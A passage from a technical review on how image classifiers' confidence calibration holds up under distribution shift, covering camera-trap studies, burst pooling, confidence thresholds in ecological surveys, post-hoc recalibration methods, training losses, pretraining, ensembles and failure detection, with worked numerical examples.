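ECE is similar in Mie and Wakayama, although accuracy differs by 25 points. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 4.7 to 2.1 points in Mie and from 6.9 to 3.1 in Shizuoka, but raised it from 8.8 to 14.7 in Wakayama. (The starting values differ slightly from those in the table.) The classifier was probably underconfident in Mie and Shizuoka and overconfident in Wakayama, so sharpening its probabilities helped in the first two regions and hurt in the third. If so, mean confidence fell from about 79% in Mie to 67% in Wakayama, less than half as much as accuracy. This may explain the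 similar ECE values, since ECE ignores whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

Region is also confounded with recording type, because the Mie data were photographs and the data from the other two regions were video. Inoshita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with video only. The accuracy gap remained, with 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka. But ECE was worse in Shizuoka, at 11.2 points compared with 7.3 in Wakayama.

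Single camera positions in Wakayama show a similar mismatch between accuracy and calibration. The field camera had the lowest accuracy, 47.2%, with an ECE of 8.2 points, while the pond camera had a higher accuracy, 73.2%, but also a higher ECE, 12.1 points. The highest ECE, 15.3 points, came from a position with only 75 images, few enough that chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 10 points.

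The lighting test measures only recall, the share of deer that the classifier finds. Recall was 63% after training on daytime images and testing on nighttime ones, and 75% with the two reversed. These figures show that the change in lighting matters, but they don't show how it affects confidence.

Wakayama was also the region where new species were hardest to detect. This can't be because the region was new, since the training and test images in this test come from the same regions. Wakayama's images may simply be harder, which would also explain some of its low accuracy in the other tests. Results pooled over regions don't show this difference. Overall, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.825, and the best combination of network and score reached 0.955. On iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues withheld 40% of the classes from training, and their ResNet-50's softmax score separated correct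 predictions from images of the withheld species with an AUROC of 0.855.

Wakayama remained the hardest region with four different networks, so Inoshita and colleagues conclude that its difficulty is inherent in the data. But the choice of network also had a large effect. Accuracy in Wakayama rose from 59.3% to 80.3% with DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, which halves the error rate. The ECE and AURC results by region are for the BioCLIP classifier, the least accurate of the four in Wakayama, so they probably overstate the problem for a user with a better network.

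### How pooling a burst changes confidence

Ecologists often want one answer for a whole burst of pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) studied how to combine the predictions for individual pictures. They trained five networks on 368,786 animal crops, mostly from France, and tested them on images from separate projects in the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. MegaDetector had already removed the empty frames.

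Some of the networks were well calibrated in these new places even on single images. Without recalibration, ECE in Portugal was 2.4 points for a ConvNeXt and 5.0 for a Swin Transformer, but 34.3 for MobileNet, a small network for use inside cameras. The more accurate networks generally had lower ECE. All five networks were pretrained on the large version of ImageNet. The validation images for each species also came from different partner organisations than the training images, so the researchers could stop training when performance on other organisations' cameras was best.

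They treated images taken at the same camera within ten seconds of each other as one sequence, and compared four ways of pooling the predictions for its frames. One averages the softmax probabilities. Another averages the logits and then applies the softmax. The other two keep only the prediction with the highest probability or the highest logit.

For example, suppose a burst has three frames and the model classifies each one as deer or boar. The deer logit is 4 higher than the boar logit in the first frame, 1 higher in the second and 1 lower in the third, so the probabilities of deer are 98%, 73% and 27%.

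| Pooling method | Calculation | Confidence in "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | (0.98 + 0.73 + 0.27) / 3 | 66% |
| Average logit | softmax of the mean difference, 1.33 | 79% |
| Highest probability | first frame only | 98% |

Averaging the probabilities across frames tends to make the result underconfident, because it raises accuracy without raising confidence. Accuracy improves by up to 10 points, for MobileNet in Portugal. The averaged confidence can't exceed the mean confidence of the single frames, and it is lower whenever the frames disagree about the species. Averaging was among the two most accurate methods in the study but had the worst calibration.

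Dussert and colleagues found that keeping the highest probability had the opposite effect, making the networks overconfident. The highest probability is the most extreme of several imperfect estimates, and a longer burst gives more chances for one of them to be too high.

Averaging the logits gave the lowest ECE, 1.17 points on average, and nearly the best accuracy. A clear frame counts for more than under the first method, because a logit can keep growing while a probability stops at 1. If the frames were independent evidence and both species were equally likely beforehand, it would be correct to add the three differences, which gives 98%. But frames taken a second apart mostly repeat the same evidence, so the sum would overstate it.

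The good calibration also depends on two errors that cancel. Dussert and colleagues explain that averaging logits makes predictions slightly underconfident, which offsets neural networks' usual overconfidence. If a developer has already corrected the confidences of single images, the pooled confidences may therefore be too low, so the developer should check calibration again on whole bursts.

Pooling also changes the sample over which ECE is calculated, even when the cameras are the same. The sequences ranged from 1 to 213 images, so an animal that lingers in front of the camera can dominate the ECE for single images but counts only once after pooling.

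### What confidence thresholds do to ecological estimates

Many ecologists discard predictions below a fixed confidence threshold. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, warn that this can remove whole survey sites from a study and can bias the results if low confidence is related to what the study measures. They don't measure the size of the effect, but simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

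Suppose that 100 deer pass a camera in open grassland and another 100 pass one in dense forest. If photographs of 90 deer in the grassland and 45 in the forest clear the confidence threshold, deer appear to be twice as common in the grassland. Rare species can be missed altogether. If a site has three photographs of a badger and each has an independent 40% chance of clearing the threshold, there is a 22% chance that none does and the site seems to have no badgers.

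False records cause the opposite problem in studies of where a species lives. If a classifier confidently mistakes 0.5% of deer for boar, a site with 1,000 deer images will have about five false boar records. Those errors hardly affect the deer count, but one may be enough to mark boar as present. Raising the confidence threshold removes some false records but also more of the real ones, and it wouldn't remove mistakes like those in Wakayama with a confidence of 0.97 or more.

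*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* tested SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. SpeciesNet gives a broader label such as "mammal" when its confidence is low, which is similar to applying a threshold. It gave a species label to 57% of the images and was right in 93.6% of those cases, so about 3.6% of all images got the wrong species. The regional classifier, which was about 90% accurate, gave the wrong species for roughly 8% of images but left far fewer without a species label.

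The share of images with a correct species label varied by habitat and species. SpeciesNet labeled the species correctly in only 34.2% of the images from the woodland in Malawi. For roan antelope, aardvark, rhinoceros and some other species, the share was at most 22%. An ecologist who kept only its species-level labels would miss more than three quarters of the images of these animals, and a comparison between species or habitats would partly reflect differences in how often SpeciesNet labels species correctly.

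Users can't rely on results from familiar cameras to choose a confidence threshold for a new one. For example, *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports mean confidences of 0.96 to 0.99 per species for its detector of British mammals. The test images come from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images, and the paper leaves performance at new sites to future work.

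Cohen and colleagues propose keeping every prediction and modelling how the classifier's confidences relate to the truth. They study the body condition of deer, which experts score from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). For each image, a classifier produces a vector C of five confidences. If the true score is y, the model assumes:

C ~ Dirichlet(mean α_y, precision exp(ω₀ + u·ω))

A Dirichlet distribution describes random vectors of positive numbers that sum to one. Here α_y is the typical confidence vector for deer with true score y, and u describes the quality of the image. Higher precision means that the vectors vary less around α_y. The model estimates how often a given confidence vector occurs for each true score, with help from human labels, rather than treating a confidence of 0.7 as a 70% probability. It then carries the remaining uncertainty into the ecological result. Cohen and colleagues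 applied the model to 104,464 images from 2,766 camera placements, with only 92 human labels.

This avoids a threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem of new locations. In the formula, image quality affects how much the confidences vary, but the typical vector α_y depends only on the true score. If the classifier rates thin deer as healthier at some cameras than at others, the model's estimates will include that error.

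## Can recalibration after training restore calibration under shift?

Post-hoc recalibration usually reduces overconfidence under shift but rarely removes it. It assumes that confidence relates to the truth in the same way on familiar and shifted images, much as Cohen and colleagues' model of deer condition assumes that this relationship is the same at every camera. Developers fit the correction on familiar images, where the classifier is usually more accurate than on shifted ones. In a comparison on eight tasks with realistic shifts, adding photographs unrelated to the task to the fitting data helped most. But this also tends to lower confidence on familiar images, where the confidence may already have been right.

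### Why a correction fitted on familiar images falls short

A recalibrator estimates how often the classifier is right at each level of confidence c:

g(c) = Pr(prediction is correct | confidence = c)

The estimate remains valid under a shift that changes only how many images fall at each confidence level. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images with a confidence of 0.95 and 60% of those with a confidence of 0.60. If the share of low-confidence images rises from 10% to 50%, accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, but mean confidence falls by the same amount and the classifier stays calibrated. Su and colleagues' ResNet-50, by contrast, was overconfident at practically every level on unseen subtypes, so g itself had changed.

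A two-class example shows what this does to temperature scaling. On every familiar image, the logit of the predicted class is 4 higher than the other logit, which gives 98% confidence. The classifier is right on 90% of these images, so temperature scaling sets T = 1.82 to lower the confidence to 90%. On the shifted images, the logit difference is 3 and the classifier is right 60% of the time.

| Temperature | Confidence on familiar images (90% right) | Confidence on shifted images (60% right) |
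|---|---|---|
| 1 (no recalibration) | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| 1.82 (fitted on familiar images) | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| 7.40 (fitted on shifted images) | 63.2% | 60.0% |

The ordinary fit reduces overconfidence on the shifted images from 35 points to 24. A temperature of 7.40 would remove the rest, but the developer would need labelled shifted images to find it, and that temperature would make the classifier 27 points underconfident on familiar images.

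As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the fitted temperature has to satisfy only one equation:

Σ_i z_i(y_i) = Σ_i Σ_k z_i(k) · q_i(k)

Here z_i(k) is the logit of class k for image i, q_i(k) is its recalibrated probability, and y_i is the true class. The average logit of the true class must equal the average probability-weighted logit. If the lower logit in the example is zero, both averages are 3.6 on familiar images. On shifted images at the same temperature, the true-class average is 1.8 and the weighted average is 2.5. The equation holds only over the data used for the fit, and even there it doesn't guarantee calibration within subgroups.

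*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an extreme case with satellite images. Temperature scaling worked on clear images, but when the researchers added clouds to them, one network's ECE was 40.0 points without recalibration and 40.3 with it.

### Recalibrators that use only the logits

Three common methods transform the logits z before the softmax:

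temperature scaling: q = softmax(z / T)

vector scaling: q = softmax(w ⊙ z + b)

matrix scaling: q = softmax(Wz + b)

In vector scaling, w and b contain one scale and one offset for each class, and ⊙ multiplies each logit by its class's scale. In matrix scaling, W is a full matrix, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. All three methods fit their constants by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the validation set, −Σ log q(y), which penalises a low probability for the true class.

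Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. In its basic form, it finds the non-decreasing step function f that minimises

Σ_i (f(c_i) − r_i)²

where c_i is the confidence of prediction i and r_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose four predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are wrong, right, wrong and right. The outcomes at 0.7 and 0.8 are in the wrong order for a non-decreasing function, so the method averages them, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

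If the classifier is right on every validation image on the top step, isotonic regression gives that step a confidence of exactly 1. If the classifier then mislabels a shifted image that lands there, that error also gets a confidence of 1.

Guo and colleagues compared these methods on in-distribution images. The results below are for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with the methods fitted on 5,000 validation images.

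| Method | Constants to fit | ECE, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5 |
| Isotonic regression | depends on the data | 5.0 |

Matrix scaling overfit badly, with twice as many constants as images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same scale for every class, so its extra constants added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that neural networks' miscalibration is simple enough for one constant to correct, but they assume that the validation and test images come from the same distribution. On unseen subtypes, vector scaling's extra constants usually made the correction transfer worse.

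### A different temperature for each image

A single temperature cannot suit both familiar and unfamiliar images, so several newer methods compute a separate temperature for each image. These methods rely on a signal that an image is unfamiliar, and the accuracy of that signal limits how well they work.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the energy of the logits:

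F(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Energy contains information that the softmax discards. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (10, 6) and (4, 0) both give a confidence of 98%, but their energies are about −10 and −4. Networks tend to produce larger logits, and so lower energies, on images they classify correctly.

Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified images and another to those of wrongly classified ones. The wrong group also includes a few images from outside the trained classes. The temperature is then

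T(x) = T_0 − θ_1 · P_right(F(x)) + θ_2 · P_wrong(F(x))

where T_0 is the ordinary fitted temperature and the two P terms are the heights of the bell curves at the image's energy. The method chooses θ_1 and θ_2 to minimise the squared difference between the recalibrated probabilities and the true labels.

For example, suppose the curves have means of −10 and −5 and a standard deviation of 2, with T_0 = 1.5, θ_1 = 2 and θ_2 = 10. The image with logits (10, 6) gets a temperature of 1.19 and a confidence of 97%. The image with logits (4, 0) gets a temperature of 3.26 and a confidence of 77%. If an image's energy is far outside both curves, both heights are nearly zero and the temperature returns to about 1.5, so the most unusual images may get almost no correction.

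Kim and Kwon tested the method on artificially corrupted images. The table gives ECE in points for a DenseNet-201, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption.

| Dataset | None | Temperature | Isotonic | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Energy-based calibration has the lowest ECE in every row, but it is also the only method in the table that was fitted using unrelated images. Its lower ECE could therefore be due to either the energy or the extra images.

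Density-aware calibration, by Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measures unfamiliarity by distance. At each layer l of the network, the method takes the image's features, averages them over positions in the image and scales them to unit length. It then finds the distance s_l to the k-th nearest training image, where k is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

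T(x) = w_0 + Σ_l w_l · s_l(x)

The layer weights can't be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. With one layer, where w_0 = 0.5 and w_1 = 2, an image at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of 1.3 and one at distance 0.9 gets 2.3. If both have a two-class logit difference of 4, their confidences are 96% and 85%. The developer then applies an ordinary recalibrator, such as temperature scaling, to the rescaled logits.

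The method fits its weights to how the chance of an error rises with distance among familiar validation images, then extrapolates that trend to images farther away. On corrupted images, adding it before temperature scaling lowered ECE for all twelve networks that Tomani and colleagues tested, by anywhere from 0.02 to 5 points. When Kim and Kwon added it to their own method, ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images fell from 11.9 points to 9.0, but it rose from 6.0 to 7.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0 to 5.7 on ImageNet.

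Unseen subtypes are harder for any method based on distance. In the networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch, images of unseen subtypes lay slightly closer to a class centre than images of seen ones. Density-aware calibration also uses earlier layers and individual neighbours, so it may pick up differences that don't show in the distance to a class centre. But if unfamiliar images don't lie further away, it won't lower their confidence.

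*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature from an image's rank by confidence instead of the confidence itself. This makes the method less sensitive to a shift that scales all logits but keeps the images in roughly the same order. But on unseen subtypes, the model misclassifies images at the same rank more often than before, and a temperature based on rank can't account for that change.

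### How unrelated images enter the fit

Another approach keeps the recalibrator simple and changes the data used to fit it. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) transformed the validation images before fitting. This improved calibration under shift, but according to Kim and Kwon, it made in-distribution calibration worse than it was without recalibration. The method's success also depends on whether the transformations resemble the real shift.

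Outlier exposure uses images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues took photographs of surfaces and materials from a collection called Textures, and used the same collection for every task, including chest X-rays. A texture has no correct label among the trained classes, so they gave every class an equal target of 1/K, where K is the number of classes. They then mixed these images with the ordinary validation set and fitted the recalibrator on both. For temperature scaling, the loss is:

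L(T) = −Σ_familiar log q(y) − Σ_unrelated (1/K) Σ_k log q(k)

The loss on unrelated images is smallest when all classes have the same probability, which happens as the temperature T goes to infinity. Adding an unrelated image therefore raises the fitted temperature, unless the network already gives it the same logit for every class. The loss on familiar images keeps the temperature from growing without limit.

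In the two-class example, suppose the developer adds one unrelated image, whose logits also differ by 4, for every ten familiar ones. The fitted temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17. Confidence on the shifted images falls from 83.9% to 80.0%, so overconfidence drops from 24 points to 20. Confidence on familiar images falls from 90.0% to 86.4%, which is now too low.

In energy-based calibration, unrelated images enter the fit twice. Their energies help to shape the bell curve for wrong predictions, and they also count in the squared error, with a target of zero for every class. The zeros look like a stronger demand than 1/K, but they have the same effect:

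Σ_k (q_k − 1/K)² = Σ_k q_k² − 1/K

The two versions of the squared error differ only by a constant, so the same probabilities minimise both.

### The test on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether these methods work on realistic shifts. They trained 240 models from scratch, using six architectures and five training losses on each of eight tasks. Another 180 models started from networks pretrained on large datasets, for a total of 420. They compared what they count as ten post-hoc calibrators, mainly temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and energy-based calibration, each with and without unrelated images. They also added density-aware calibration to several of them.

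| Task | Classes | What changes at test time | Trade-off with in-distribution calibration | Effect of density-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | subtypes | yes | little |
| Entity-30 | 30 | subtypes | yes | little |
| iWildCam | 182 | cameras, species frequencies | – | – |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 2 | hospital, staining of the tissue | yes | worse with two calibrators |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | scanner, patients, frequency of disease | yes | little |
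| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | equipment, patients, frequency of disease | yes | – |
| Breast density | 4 | scanner | – | large gain |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs replaced by paintings, sketches and other images | – | – |

A dash means the paper's text doesn't single out an effect. The paper plots ECE for each task instead of printing the values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

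On all eight tasks and for every training loss, calibrators fitted with texture photographs gave the best calibration under shift, by both ECE and the Brier score. Plain temperature scaling fitted this way was at least as good as energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon had designed for shifted images. Among methods with the same access to unrelated images, the differences between calibrators were not statistically significant. The extra images, rather than the energy formula, therefore seem to explain most of the advantage that Kim and Kwon found.

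The significance tests count each pair of architecture and task as a separate case, for a total of 48 among the models trained from scratch. But the six architectures on each task share the same training and test images, so the evidence is closer to eight independent comparisons. Agreement across eight tasks, with images as different as mammograms and wildlife photographs, is still good evidence that exposure helps single models. The agreement also held for the pretrained models, but not when Roschewitz and colleagues combined several models into an ensemble.

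Density-aware calibration helped much less on Living-17 and Entity-30 than on corrupted images, as would be expected if networks represent unseen subtypes much like their training images. The difference is also a reason to be careful with any recalibrator tested only on corruptions, since noise and blur affect networks more strongly than a new kind of animal does.

### What the texture photographs contribute

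Temperature scaling applies the same constant to every image, so the only effect of the texture photographs is to raise the temperature. The recalibrator can't learn from them to recognise unfamiliar images. A developer could get exactly the same confidences by multiplying the ordinary temperature by the right factor.

Two other results also suggest that exposure works mainly by lowering confidence in general. Energy-based calibration did no better than a single temperature, even though it can treat each image differently. The textures' similarity to the task's images also made no clear difference. In the networks' features, the textures were much closer to the task's images on some tasks than on others, but exposure helped in both cases.

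The photographs may still be a useful guide to how far confidence should fall. A network that is very confident about a picture of gravel may also be too confident about an unfamiliar animal, and the fit gives such a network a higher temperature. Comparing exposure with the same fixed increase in temperature for every network would test this, but Roschewitz and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

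Lowering a model's confidence improves its calibration only if the model is overconfident on the shifted images. In the SatoyamaCT benchmark, the camera-trap classifier for Mie and Shizuoka was probably underconfident in those regions, although both were new to it. A higher temperature would have made its calibration worse there, and a developer without labelled images from the new region would have no direct way of detecting this.

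Even when exposure helps under shift, it can worsen in-distribution calibration, as it did on several of the eight tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of the system's images will be unfamiliar. In Su and colleagues' results for Living-17, a temperature that suits unseen subtypes adds about 8 points of ECE on seen subtypes and removes about 16 on unseen ones, compared with the ordinary fit. By this rough estimate, it lowers the average calibration error only if more than about a third of the images are unfamiliar.

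On iWildCam, Roschewitz and colleagues don't report this trade-off, perhaps because of how the benchmark splits its images. The WILDS baseline was about 7 points more accurate on validation images from familiar cameras than on test images from those cameras. A temperature fitted on the easier validation images would leave the classifier overconfident on both familiar and new cameras, so lowering its confidence further could help on both.

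### How many unrelated images to add

Kim and Kwon added unrelated images equal to 2% of the validation set for CIFAR-10, 8% for CIFAR-100 and 28% for ImageNet, but gave no rule for choosing the amount. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the amount and chose 10% of the validation set, which is about 660 photographs for Living-17, 730 for iWildCam and 4,300 for the breast-density task.

Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% because, for most calibrators and datasets, it lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other amount they tried gave lower error on both in-distribution and shifted images. But if each added image improves calibration under shift and worsens it in-distribution, every amount lies on the front, including zero. A developer therefore can't use the rule to decide how to balance the two. The researchers also found that the ideal amount differs between datasets, and they derived the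 rule from the same eight tasks they used for their main results.

A simple calculation shows why no single percentage can suit every shift. Suppose there are many classes and the network's logits look the same on familiar, shifted and unrelated images. An unrelated image then affects the fit almost like a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. If the developer adds r unrelated images for each familiar one, the fitted confidence falls from the familiar accuracy a to about

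a / (1 + r)

At 90% accuracy, the 10% rule lowers confidence to about 82%. If accuracy under shift is 60%, the developer would need r = 50%. The table applies the same formula to accuracies that Su et al. and Jaeger et al. measured with a ResNet-50.

| Shift | Accuracy, familiar → shifted | Unrelated images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17, unseen subtypes | 89.2% → 56.8% | 57% |
| iNat-25, unseen species | 76.2% → 63.6% | 20% |
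| iWildCam, new cameras | 76.2% → 73.2% | 4% |

These percentages show that the right amount depends on how far accuracy will fall, which a developer doesn't know without labels from the new setting. They can't be applied directly, because a network's logits usually differ between the three kinds of image. For instance, an unrelated image with nearly equal logits hardly affects the temperature.

### What changes for a system that can abstain

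A system that abstains relies on how its predictions are ranked by confidence. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change this ranking. If the developer resets the threshold after recalibration so that the system still answers 80% of the validation images, it will answer exactly the same images as before, both familiar and shifted. If the developer keeps the old threshold, the system will answer fewer images.

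With more than two classes, or with a separate temperature for each image, recalibration can change how images rank by confidence. Kim and Kwon measured how well the recalibrated confidence separates ordinary ImageNet photographs from textures. The AUROC was 0.814 without recalibration, 0.817 with temperature scaling and 0.823 with energy-based calibration. On CIFAR-100 the values were 0.742, 0.748 and 0.750. These figures measure detection of images outside the trained classes, not of wrong predictions within them. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't measure failure AUROC, so their results don't show whether exposure helps a system decide which shifted images to leave to a person.

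## Do training losses, pretraining and ensembles help?

Recalibration adjusts the confidences of a trained network. Developers can also train with a loss that discourages extreme confidence, start from a pretrained network, or average the predictions of several networks (an ensemble). In the eight-task comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, pretraining and ensembles improved calibration under shift with or without recalibration. The losses consistently helped only when recalibration wasn't used. One of them, label smoothing, also tends to make wrong predictions harder to detect.

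### How the losses limit confidence

Networks normally train on cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class. This loss keeps falling as p_y approaches 1, so training keeps raising the confidence even on images that the network already classifies correctly. Three popular alternatives weaken or reverse that pressure:

label smoothing: −Σ_k t_k log p_k, with t_y = 1 − λ + λ/K and t_k = λ/K for every other class

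entropy regularisation: −log p_y + α Σ_k p_k log p_k

focal loss: −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y

K is the number of classes, and λ, α and γ set the strength of each method. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the difference over all classes. Entropy regularisation lowers the loss when the predicted probabilities are more spread out. Focal loss reduces the cross-entropy of images with a high p_y, so training concentrates on the others.

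The table uses a three-class prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, where the first class is correct. It shows how strongly each loss pushes the top logit up or down (the negative gradient), and the confidence at which the push would stop. The parameters are λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, as Roschewitz and colleagues used, and γ = 3.

| Loss | Push on the top logit | Push stops at a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
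| Cross-entropy | +0.020 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | −0.013 | 0.967 |
| Entropy regularisation | +0.011 | 0.9999 |
| Both together | −0.022 | 0.949 |
| Focal loss | +0.0000006 | 1 |

Label smoothing pushes the logit down because the predicted probability, 0.98, is above the target it sets. Entropy regularisation roughly halves the upward push on the logit and reverses it only at extreme confidence. Focal loss never reverses the push, but makes it so weak that the image has almost no further influence on training.

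### Lower confidence from the start

Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best under shift. Among networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living-17 and Entity-30, its ECE was about half that of cross-entropy. Neither method alone was as consistent. Class-averaged accuracy was similar across the losses, so the improvement came mostly from better confidence estimates.

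Roschewitz and colleagues used the same λ and α for every task and chose them for good average calibration on in-distribution images, so they didn't tune the losses to the shifts. But a loss that lowers confidence in general will help whenever the network would otherwise be overconfident, as networks usually are on unseen subtypes. Fitting a recalibrator with unrelated texture photographs has a similar effect, and the two approaches did not differ significantly in ECE under shift.

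After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. This would make sense if the losses mainly change the scale of the logits. Temperature scaling resets that scale to suit the familiar images, so it can undo much of the reduction in confidence that the loss produced. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that developers who recalibrate don't need a special loss.

### Starting from a pretrained network

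To test pretraining, Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, which are foundation models, or general-purpose networks already trained on very large datasets. For medical tasks they added BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images with text. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever recalibrator they used.

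Size doesn't explain the advantage. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A mid-sized vision transformer that started from DINOv2 weights was also better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better confidence estimates rather than better accuracy. The gain was especially large in the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. ECE improved too, but it also improves when accuracy falls less under shift and confidence is unchanged. In the IN-25 subtype experiment, at least, pretraining made the confidences themselves more responsive.

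Without recalibration, the combined loss was again the best choice. It gave the best calibration under shift on six of the eight tasks, but made in-distribution calibration worse on three of those six.

### Why an average of calibrated networks is underconfident

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three randomly chosen networks and averaged their predictions. With every recalibration strategy they compared, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while recalibrating the averaged predictions gave lower in-distribution ECE on five tasks.

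Averaging the predictions of several networks, like averaging those for the frames of a camera-trap burst, usually raises accuracy but can't raise mean confidence. If the members are calibrated, the ensemble's mean confidence is therefore below its accuracy by at least the gain in accuracy.

Suppose an ensemble has three members and there are two classes. Each member always assigns 80% confidence to its predicted class, and the members' errors are independent. On familiar images each member is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. On shifted images it is right only 60% of the time. The averaged confidence in the majority class is 80% when all three members agree and (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60% when one disagrees.

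| | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one member | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy of the ensemble | 89.6% | 64.8% |
| Mean confidence of the ensemble | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| ECE of one member | 0 | 20.0 |
| ECE of the ensemble | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| ECE of the ensemble, recalibrated on familiar images | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The average is badly underconfident on familiar images, but on shifted images the same drop in confidence nearly cancels the members' overconfidence. Temperature scaling after averaging (T = 0.31) sharpens the probabilities to correct the underconfidence on familiar images, which makes the ensemble overconfident again on shifted ones. The cancellation is nearly exact only because accuracy on shifted images is 60%. At 70%, the plain average would be 11 points underconfident on them. Real networks also share many of their errors, which makes both effects smaller.

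Underconfidence from averaging may also explain why texture photographs, which helped single networks, often hurt ensembles. The photographs lower each member's confidence, and averaging lowers it further. On the eye-disease, breast-density and tumour tasks, adding the photographs worsened the ensembles' calibration under shift, and worsened it even more in-distribution. The combined loss also lowers each member's confidence, but ensembles of unrecalibrated networks trained with it were better calibrated under shift on every task than those trained with cross-entropy, though their in-distribution ECE was worse on five.

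Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. They used ordinary temperature scaling on each member before averaging, and no texture photographs. However, they require running three large networks on every image.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

Methods that improve calibration can make failure detection worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several losses known to improve calibration. They also tested mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives in-distribution results for a 110-layer ResNet, with AURC in thousandths.

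| Training | CIFAR-10 failure AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 failure AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.908 | 9.9 | 0.850 | 93.9 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 10.7 | 0.842 | 96.6 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 15.1 | 0.840 | 95.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 24.5 | 0.829 | 111.2 |

Focal loss cut this network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.1 points to 1.6 and barely changed the ranking. Mixup cut ECE to 3.0 but made the ranking clearly worse. Label smoothing did the most harm, lowering failure AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on all four architectures tested on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup slightly improved AURC on three of the four architectures.

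Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods lower confidence on all images, including those the network classifies correctly, so the confidences of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. As evidence, they show that label smoothing and mixup raise ECE among correct predictions. But any method that lowers all confidences would do that, even if it left their order unchanged. Explaining a worse ranking requires a reason why correct predictions lose more confidence than wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration* does not give one, and neither does the general warning in the follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), that many calibration methods hinder failure detection.

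### How label smoothing disturbs the order

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found such a reason in the gradients. Let P be the true probability that the network's prediction for an image is correct. A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would give the prediction a confidence of (1 − λ)P + λ/K. This rises with P, so the ranking would be ideal. But real networks fit some images much better than others, and the effect of smoothing on the top logit during training depends on P. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push of:

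λ · (P − 1/K)

Suppose two predictions have the same confidence, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other has a 30% chance. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push on the top logit is 0.095 for the first and 0.030 for the second. Training therefore suppresses the top logit of the more reliable prediction about three times as strongly, and the less reliable one can end up ranked above it.

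This argument is about training images, so it doesn't prove that the same happens on new ones. Xia and colleagues checked this on ImageNet test images with a ResNet-50. After training with label smoothing, wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct predictions with the same softmax confidence. After ordinary training, the top logits of the two groups were about the same.

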